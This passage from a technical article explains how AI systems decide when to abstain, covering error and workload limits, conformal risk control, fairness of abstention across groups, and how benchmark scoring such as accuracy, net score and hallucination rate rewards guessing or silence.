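| Method | What the designer sets | What else the method requires | Answers among the ten | Answers among the eight | Expected error rate on the eight |
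|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The penalty for an error | A calibrated probability for each case | 5 | 3 | 13.3% |
| Error limit | The highest acceptable error rate | A good ranking and a labelled sample | 5 | 2 | 10% |
| Workload limit | The largest share to decline | A good ranking and an unlabelled sample | 5 | 4 | 17.5% |

Under the error limit, the system now declines the question at 0.8, even though its answer is as likely to be right as before. The two easy questions had been keeping the average error rate down. Conversely, a system that receives more easy questions can answer riskier hard ones and still meet its limit. A single answer can therefore have more than a 10% chance of being wrong under a 10% error limit. Under a workload limit, harder questions lead to more errors, because reviewers can still take only the same number of cases.

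Franc and colleagues prove that all three problems nevertheless have the same form of solution when the underlying probabilities are known. The system answers if the chance of error is below a threshold, declines if it is above, and may have to choose at random if it is exactly equal. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) had already shown, for problems with two classes, the same link between a workload limit and a fixed penalty for each abstention. Random choice lets a system meet its limit exactly. With an error limit of 15%, it can answer six of the original ten questions, at an expected error rate of 13.3%. Answering a seventh would raise the rate to 17.1%, but answering it only 40% of the time gives exactly 15%.

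Because the solutions have the same form, every limit implies a penalty for errors. Rearranging Chow's rule gives this penalty as *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). In the smaller set, the error limit accepts answers at 0.9 and rejects the one at 0.8, which implies a penalty of between 4 and 9 points per error. The workload limit accepts 0.7 and rejects 0.6, which implies a penalty of between 1.5 and about 2.3. Calculating the implied penalty is a useful check for an organisation that sets its threshold by staffing, because it may show that the organisation is treating errors as less serious in a busy week than in a quiet one.

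A workload limit doesn't always remove the need to decide how serious each kind of error is. *MOBA* (2019), which concerns problems with two classes, points out that a method with such a limit still uses a weight for each of the two kinds of error. A hospital that limits referrals still has to decide how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. If both errors have the same weight, the method minimises the error rate.

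### Making an error limit hold on new cases

To apply an error limit, the designer needs labelled examples that the model was not trained on, called a *calibration set*. The designer can try several thresholds on this set and keep the most lenient one whose observed error rate is under the limit, but that threshold may have met the limit by chance.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binomial test to check that a low observed error rate is unlikely to be luck. Suppose a system answers 100 calibration questions above some threshold, and the maximum acceptable error rate is 10%. If the true error rate were 10%, the system would have about a 2.4% chance of making four or fewer errors and a 5.8% chance of making five or fewer. With four errors, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, but with five, the threshold fails the test even though the observed error rate is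 only 5%. Even a system that makes no errors has to answer at least 29 calibration questions to pass.

Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will meet the error limit only by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sorts the calibration set by confidence and repeatedly halves the range in which the threshold may lie, so it tries only about 13 thresholds for 5,000 examples. It also divides the allowed probability of failure, δ, by the number of tries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they set an error limit of 2% and a δ of 0.1%. The system classified 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong.

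The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set, the average error rate on new answered cases will be within the limit. This assumes that the calibration examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same source. The guarantee does not apply to any single answer or to any particular kind of case.

*Conformal risk control* gives a different guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add one imaginary worst-case loss to the calibration results and choose the least cautious setting that still meets the limit. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the requirement is

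$$\frac{\text{total loss on } n \text{ calibration cases} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the limit. With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, the total loss can be at most 9. The method requires the calibration and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

The resulting limit applies to the average over both calibration sets and new cases, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. A particular calibration set may therefore produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of tumour pixels that a model missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. An organisation that calibrates once and then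 runs the system for a year may prefer Geifman and El-Yaniv's type of guarantee, although it usually means answering fewer cases.

Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The number of wrong answers as a share of *all* cases meets this condition, since declining a case can't add a wrong answer. Selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, doesn't meet it because declining a case can remove a right answer. If a system gives nine right answers and one wrong one, and a stricter threshold removes three of the right answers, the error rate rises from 10% to 14%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the true loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

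*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two repairs. The first replaces each case's loss with its worst value at any stricter setting, and the second does the same to the average loss. The first doesn't work for selective risk in its usual form, which gives a right answer a loss of 0, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention α. A strict enough threshold withholds every right answer, so the worst loss for each case is at least α. With the imaginary loss added, the average can then never meet the limit, and the system has to decline everything.

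*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces the condition with one about stability. Selective risk is then guaranteed to be at most the limit plus a correction, which depends on how far the threshold moves in the ranking when one calibration case is removed. With a good ranking, the correction is small. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and an accuracy target of 90%, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. A method that guarantees the target for 90% of calibration sets was much more conservative than either. The estimate comes from resampling the calibration set, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof of its reliability to later work.

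### A separate threshold for each group

All these guarantees are averages, so a system can meet its limit overall and still make too many errors on hard questions, or on one hospital's patients. Salem and colleagues (2026) calibrate a threshold for each group in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then each subject, then each level of difficulty within a subject. The system first tests a new question against the threshold for its most specific group. If the question fails, or the group has too few examples to certify a threshold, the system moves to the next broader group. Each broader threshold is calibrated only on the cases left over from the narrower groups, because those are harder than average.

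Testing many groups also raises the chance that a threshold passes by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of groups. In the strictest version, which uses separate calibration examples for each level, all certified thresholds meet the error limit simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Each threshold's guarantee covers the cases it handles, so when a question moves up to a broader group, the limit applies only to the average error across the cases handled there.

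Salem and colleagues tested the method with a 10% error limit and a δ of 5%. On ARC-Challenge, the set of hard science questions, a single threshold let Qwen3-4B answer 84.9% with an average error rate of 7.0%. However, the measured error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 random trials. With the hierarchy, the error rate never exceeded 10%, but coverage fell to 47.8%. Salem and colleagues attribute the 11% to the small calibration set. Another likely reason is that their single-threshold method picks the most lenient of 100 candidates and, unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, doesn't correct for the number tried. Salem and colleagues call this baseline conformal risk control, but its binomial test makes it closer to Geifman and El-Yaniv's method.

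To measure how much of the improvement came from the groups, Salem and colleagues gave a single threshold the same coverage as the hierarchy. For Qwen3-4B, the worst-affected difficulty group then exceeded the limit in 1% of trials under either method, so almost all the extra safety came from answering fewer questions. The hierarchy does find a safe level of coverage automatically, whereas the single threshold's coverage was copied from it. On the harder MMLU-Pro test, two of the three models had error rates above 56%, and no useful threshold could bring them below 10%.

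### When the cases change

A threshold may no longer be safe when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, it never did. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials.

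Separate thresholds work here because only the mix of groups has changed. If the questions within a group become harder, or the system produces its scores differently, the old calibration set no longer represents the new cases. Changing the prompt can cause this problem. A threshold calibrated on an ordinary prompt gave Qwen3-4B an error rate of 20.3% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Recalibrating on the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

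The remedy is to collect new labels, often only a modest number. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge, 25 labelled questions from the new test were too few to certify any threshold. With 50, the model could answer 27.7% of the questions, and with 500, 70.4%. Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new ones let it answer only about 38%. It is harder to notice that the cases have changed, because a system may keep producing high confidence scores while its error rate rises.

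Labelling mistakes can also move the threshold. Randomly flipping 10% of the calibration labels cut Qwen3-4B's coverage on ARC-Challenge from 84.9% to 8.5%, though the error rate stayed within the limit. Most of the model's answers were right, so most of the flips marked right answers as wrong, which made the threshold stricter. A grader that tends to accept wrong answers would make the threshold looser, and the certified error rate would then be below the true rate.

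### When the score or the price is wrong

Chow's rule relies on calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the expected gain based on the stated confidence is 0.6 points per answer, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.2. Choosing the threshold that earns the most points on labelled examples avoids this problem. Setting the threshold to meet a limit on errors or workload also avoids it, because this method uses only the order of the scores.

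A poor ranking is harder to fix. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score may leave the system with few questions it can answer within the error limit. In Salem and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B under the 10% error limit, the system could answer 84.9% of the questions using the probability of the chosen option as its score, but only 5.0% using the score from a simple probe of the model's internal activations.

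The right penalty for an error may also differ from one question to the next. Suppose a model is 80% sure of both a film's release date and a drug dose. If an error loses 1 point for the film and 9 for the dose, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.9, so the model should answer the first question and decline the second. No single confidence threshold can produce both decisions. A single error limit can't either, because it counts the two errors equally.

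One option is to set a penalty for each type of question and apply Chow's rule to each type separately. Another is to rank cases by expected loss instead of the chance of error, which Franc and colleagues' results allow. The film answer then has an expected loss of 0.2 and the dose answer 1.8. Both approaches require the system to recognise the type of question and someone to set the penalties, though who has the right to set them is a separate question. Ravikumar recommends publishing results over a range of penalties, so that readers can use the one that fits their situation.

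### When abstention helps some groups more than others

Declining uncertain cases can raise a system's average accuracy and still leave some groups worse served than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In one of them, MultiNLI, the model judged how two sentences relate in meaning. When the model declined half of all cases, accuracy on the group it had handled worst rose from 65% to 75%. Accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

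On CelebA, where the model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, abstention lowered the worst group's accuracy. This can happen when a model makes confident mistakes about a group. Suppose it gives ten answers about members of that group: two right with high confidence, four right with low confidence, and four wrong with high confidence. If it withholds the low-confidence answers, its accuracy falls from 60% to 33%, because only two of the remaining six are right.

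Models often make confident mistakes because they rely on a misleading clue. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss the fluid in patients without a tube. Jones and colleagues note that these patients matter most, because they may still be undiagnosed and untreated. On these X-rays, abstaining sometimes raised accuracy for the worst-performing group and sometimes lowered it.

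Jones and colleagues separated these effects from the general loss of coverage by comparing the real systems with a baseline that had the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over the groups at random. The worst group did substantially better in the baseline. Abstaining based on the confidence scores therefore favoured groups that already had high accuracy.

If the confidences had been calibrated within each group, accuracy on CelebA could not have fallen. Each group's accuracy would have equaled the average confidence of its accepted answers, which cannot fall as the threshold becomes stricter. Calibration over the whole population isn't enough, because overconfidence about one group can cancel underconfidence about another.

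Jones and colleagues' own remedy was to train models to have similar accuracy on every group without abstaining, using a method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest error. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires group labels during training, which developers may not have or may not be allowed to use.

*FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention reduced errors but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. Its effect on that balance was as unpredictable as the effect of declining cases at random. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that predictions tend to be less certain for under-represented groups, so a system that withholds uncertain predictions will do so more often for those groups.

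Language can have a similar effect. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), multilingual models recognised unsolvable mathematics problems about equally often in English, French and Greek, but they wrongly declined more of the solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, a study of models that match images with text, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) show that two groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. Adding random noise to the score also narrows the coverage gap, as would deciding at random whether to answer, so they compared each alternative score with a noisy version of the original. Which score was fairest depended on the dataset. A designer therefore can't assume that a score that is fair on one dataset will be fair on another.

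Equal coverage may also conflict with an equal error limit. If one group's questions are harder, the system has to answer a smaller share of them to stay within the same limit. To equalise coverage, it would have to give that group answers that are more likely to be wrong or withhold reliable answers from the others. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits each group's error rate but leaves coverage unequal.

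Unequal abstention is not always a sign of unfair treatment. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether students will answer mathematics questions correctly. The models had a target of declining 20% of cases, and they declined 19–22% for female students, male students and those who gave no gender. By age, the rates ranged from 15–18% for the youngest students to 22–29% for the oldest, probably because older students get harder questions. To check such explanations, Ravikumar suggests comparing groups on questions of equal difficulty and reporting both how often the system abstains and how accurate it is when it answers.

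## Which scoring schemes reward guessing, and which reward silence?

Any test-scoring scheme puts a value on right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it implies a confidence threshold for answering, even if its designers never chose one. Accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, implies a threshold of zero, because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. Some hallucination rates have the opposite fault, because a model can never improve them by answering instead of abstaining, even if the answer is right.

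### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about ten right and 3,640 wrong. It would still have higher accuracy than a model that always said "I don't know."

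Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the best guess scores more on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is. A guess can never score less than an abstention, and at least one of the possible answers must have some chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues, whose argument first appeared as a preprint in September 2025, also say that developers compare test scores when they choose training data, model designs and training methods, so habits that raise scores tend to survive. A technique that makes a model more cautious may prevent many false answers and still lower its test scores. The researchers therefore expect separate hallucination tests to help little while the main tests still reward guessing.

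To illustrate the problem, they tried a simple precaution on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the model gave the first one; otherwise it abstained. The table gives results per 100 questions, without and with this check. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns.

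| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with an error penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises every model's score when each error loses 1 point. With the check, GPT-5 gives 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. A penalty of a little over half a point per error would be enough for all four models to score higher with the check. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an *open rubric*.

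Kalai and colleagues also prove a result about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones missing from its training data. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often such missing facts will come up. In a simplified setting, they show that this share is also roughly a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if its training data contains no errors. The bound assumes that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, as pretraining tends to make it. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so the bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

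### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appeared on four influential leaderboards in June 2025. The benchmarks include multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems. Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, for instance, scores broken code the same as an admission of uncertainty.

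The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score below a partly invented answer. Automatic grading can further reward bluffing, since language models sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

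Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports calibration error, but a low calibration error doesn't mean that a model avoids false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence has a calibration error of zero. Anyone who ignored the stated confidence would still get only false answers.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and better tests exist. HELM, a large collection of tests that one of the four leaderboards draws on, includes questions about social bias for which "can't tell" is the right answer. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. But those questions count towards HELM's safety leaderboard, not the capabilities leaderboard that it lists first. The ten also overlap heavily with the benchmarks that developers publish results for. Google's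 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included several.

More recent rankings give abstention only a little more weight. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, bases its main index on nine tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Only one, AA-Omniscience, explicitly scores a wrong answer below an abstention. The part that depends on avoiding wrong answers makes up 5% of the index.

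### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

OpenAI's own figures for two of its small models on SimpleQA show how far accuracy can depart from a score with penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answers | Score with an error penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but 47 points lower with an error penalty of 1. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so GPT-5-mini comes out ahead with any penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04 points. A user would have to consider a false answer almost harmless to prefer o4-mini.

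Kalai and colleagues repeated the test and got the same reversal. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of the questions and wrong on 20.8%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, they score −4.8 and −56.2. A model that never answered would score 0, which is higher than both.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from guessing, because the two models also differ in knowledge and training. The experiment with the consistency check is better evidence on that point because it compares each model with itself.

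### A hallucination rate that rewards silence

Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025 as a test that would penalise guessing. Its first version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without tools (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then classifies each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

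With *c* right answers and *i* wrong ones among *N* questions, the two main measures besides accuracy are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{N-c}$$

The net score is the familiar score with an error penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the replies that were not right, including abstentions and partly right answers. The three measures give a model very different reasons to answer:

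| Measure | When answering is better than declining | Score for declining everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whenever the answer has any chance of being right | 0%, the worst possible |
| Net score | When the chance of being right is above 50% | 0, the middle of the scale |
| Hallucination rate | Never | 0%, the best possible |

Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and declined questions combined, is 20/50, or 40%. If it had answered one of the declined questions wrong, the rate would be 21/50, or 42%. If it had answered that question right, the rate would still rise, to 20/49 or about 41%, because there would be one fewer declined question in the denominator.

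In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The model has only a billion parameters and declined the vast majority of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that its net score was −1. Together, the hallucination rate and net score imply that it got no more than about 1% of the questions right.

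One user took the model's hallucination rate as a sign of state-of-the-art truthfulness, asked why it was beating the best commercial systems, and suggested that it was almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB, the model's developer, replied that many of the questions were too hard for a model of that size, and that a model can reach such a rate without any knowledge by abstaining often. It recommended reading the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered. A model that knows very little can also find it easier to recognise its limits. OpenAI gives the example of a model that knows no Māori and can safely decline every question in the language, while a model that knows some has to judge each answer.

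A model can have a low hallucination rate even when most of its answers are wrong. MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model from the same group, had a rate of 22%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the model attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, so more than two thirds of its attempts failed.

A high hallucination rate is also easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) gives a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, even though the model had the highest accuracy and net score at the time. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. The model got 54% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 88% of the other 46%, or 40.5% of all questions. Its net score should therefore be 54 − 40.5 = 13.5, close to the 13 points reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *Independent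 AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, which gives the 54% accuracy figure, mistakenly describes the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all answers. The two figures would then add up to 142%.

### A net score with a fixed threshold

The same calculation gives the share of wrong answers for other models on the first version of AA-Omniscience. The last column ignores partly right answers.

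| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 88% | 13 | 57% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1% at most | about 1% | 1% | −1 | under 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | −12 | 28% |

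The two Gemini models show the net score working well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for March 2026 lists almost the same accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for its predecessor, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower. The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers without giving fewer right ones, and its net score rose by 20 points.

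The lower rows are harder to interpret because Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher than GPT-5 with less than half as many right answers. Haiku was no better at choosing which questions to answer, since the two models had similar accuracy when they answered. If GPT-5 had withheld half its answers at random, its net score would have risen from −10 to −5, just above Haiku's. Under a penalty of 1, any model that is wrong more often than right can raise its score by withholding answers at random, up to 0 if it answers nothing.

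Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 they tested, because only three scored higher. They considered the problem rare, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Six months later, MiniCPM5-1B came close to abstaining from every question.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones, so most models score lower on this version. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the leaderboard (54), followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). A model that never answers would now be far from the top.

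The ranking still depends on the penalty. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score implies it got 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate of 11% imply it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for an error were below about 0.54 points. Someone who can easily check an answer may therefore prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who has to rely on the answer may prefer Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so it can't have got more than about 49% of the questions right.

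The company's main index doesn't use the net score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so a right answer can slightly lower the index. Suppose, using rounded figures, that Fable 5.1 gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and leaves ten unanswered. If it then answers one of those ten correctly, the extra accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31, which subtracts 0.11.

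Penalties for wrong answers also magnify grading mistakes. If a grader marks a right answer wrong, the model loses 1 point under plain accuracy scoring and 2 points if each error carries a 1-point penalty. This can matter on older tests. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and in 57% of its virology questions.

### Penalties in exams

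Exam boards dealt with the same problem long before language models. OpenAI notes that some standardised tests have taken points off for wrong answers, or given partial credit for blanks, to discourage blind guessing. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so a blind guess earned 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 points on average. That penalty is a quarter the size of AA-Omniscience's, and under Chow's rule it gives a threshold of 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess is right.

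Under the old SAT rule, a student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of guessing right and gained 1/16 of a point on average by guessing. A student who disliked risk might still leave the question blank. Over 40 such questions, the cautious student would score 2.5 points less on average than an equally knowledgeable student who guessed. Test researchers have found that cautious students do skip questions on which guessing would raise their expected score, and several studies found that women skip more than men. Scores under such a penalty therefore reflect willingness to take risks as well as knowledge.

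The College Board dropped the SAT's deduction for wrong answers in 2016, saying that the new scoring was simpler and encouraged students to give their best answer to every question. That reasoning applies only partly to AI systems. Universities want to know what applicants have learned, and a deduction makes scores depend on applicants' attitude to risk as well. People who use an AI system also need to know whether it answers when it shouldn't. The lesson that carries over is to report what a model knows separately from how well it judges when to answer, because a single penalised score can't show whether the model gained points by knowing more or by leaving more questions unanswered.

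### Do test scores explain why models guess?

The proof that accuracy scoring rewards guessing is sound, but it doesn't show how much hallucination that reward causes. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, Grok 4 had 64% and GPT-5 had 81%. Their developers all faced much the same public benchmarks, so differences this large must also come from the developers' own priorities and training methods.

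Not every false answer is a low-confidence guess. Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to answer only when confident, but it still gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly. It may have learned to guess even when its confidence was low, as Kalai and colleagues' account would predict, or it may have been confident and mistaken. The hallucination rate counts both kinds of error. If a model assigns a false answer an 80% chance of being right, answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining under an error penalty of 1. Changing the scoring can therefore discourage low-confidence guesses, but reducing confident errors requires a better confidence signal.

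It is also unclear how closely developers follow these scores, though they do advertise them. Google DeepMind (2025) ranked models on its FACTS tests of factuality by overall accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 68.8%. In a June 2026 talk published as Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), a co-founder of Artificial Analysis said that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had referred to the company at recent launches. Advertising a score is weaker evidence of its influence than choosing a model because of it. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, but the paper doesn't document a case in which a developer rejected a more cautious model because it scored lower on accuracy.

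OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Anthropic has also reported a net score for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Developers can evidently accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors, at least when they also report the errors.

Ravikumar argues that a reward for guessing could act during training, when people compare models for release, or when a company decides how its product should behave. Changing how a benchmark is scored affects the comparison directly, but it affects training only if developers also train on the benchmark. Ravikumar therefore considers such changes necessary but not sufficient, and attributes some of the improvement so far to training models to be honest.

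It is less clear whether every major benchmark has to change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a much lower hallucination rate, came out after Artificial Analysis had added AA-Omniscience to its main index. If the index influenced Google, one prominent test was enough to make a difference, contrary to what Kalai and colleagues expect. If it didn't, Google had other reasons to reduce guessing. Both possibilities are consistent with the weaker claim that accuracy scores make reducing guessing less attractive.

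Better knowledge and web search would leave models fewer questions to guess on, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to guess. As OpenAI argues, accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or depend on unavailable information. On those questions, accuracy scoring still rewards inventing an answer over abstaining.

### When a failed attempt costs little

Users sometimes want a model to guess. Announcing its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis contrasts factual questions, where a model should never make things up, with tasks such as coding a new feature, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. When the penalty for an error is near zero, Chow's threshold is also near zero, and right-or-wrong grading is appropriate. SWE-bench's score of zero for abstaining is therefore not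 always a flaw.

The penalty for an error depends on how easily someone can detect it. Suppose working code saves a programmer an hour. If tests reveal a faulty attempt within six minutes, the penalty is 0.1 and the system should try whenever its chance of success is above 9%. If the fault goes unnoticed and later takes five hours to repair, the penalty is 5 and the threshold is 83%. A coding benchmark that scores both failures zero treats them as equally harmless.

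Some newer tests take away credit for serious mistakes. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office tasks, an agent that breaks a safety condition gets zero for the task, however much of it the agent completed. This gives an agent a reason to work carefully. But an agent that does nothing also gets zero, so trying can't lower an agent's score, even when it expects to fail.

Kalai and colleagues consider a fixed penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, arguably better than a threshold of zero, but not suitable for every question, because some errors do far more harm than others. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves out useful replies in between, such as a guess clearly labelled as a guess. And because people seldom state how harmful a mistake would be, a model usually has to infer it from the request.

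## Do models abstain correctly when told the penalty for errors?

Models mostly do not abstain correctly when told the penalty for errors. Several large models abstain more often when the prompt states a higher penalty, but they adjust by the wrong amount, and small open models hardly react to the size of the penalty. The wording that offers the option to abstain often changes their behaviour more than the penalty's size does.

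### Open rubrics

An open rubric states the scoring rule next to the question, as some exam papers do. Kalai and colleagues tested a version with a note after the question telling the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and that an abstention will count as 75% correct. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the rule is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points per error. To measure plain accuracy, they instead told the model never to abstain and to guess if unsure.

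When the prompt says when to abstain, a cautious model no longer loses accuracy by abstaining, because it can guess when told to. With no such rule, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA's questions and was less accurate than o4-mini, though 43% of the answers it did give were right. When told never to abstain, it declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% of all questions right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only about six more correct ones, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

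### Four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues also repeated their consistency check with the rule stated. The check makes a model abstain if its two answers to a question disagree. Without a stated rule, it had lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the new results per 100 SimpleQA questions, without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, told never to abstain | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
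|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With the rule stated, the check raises every score. The models aren't allowed to abstain in the accuracy column, so the gains there come from replacing the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers.

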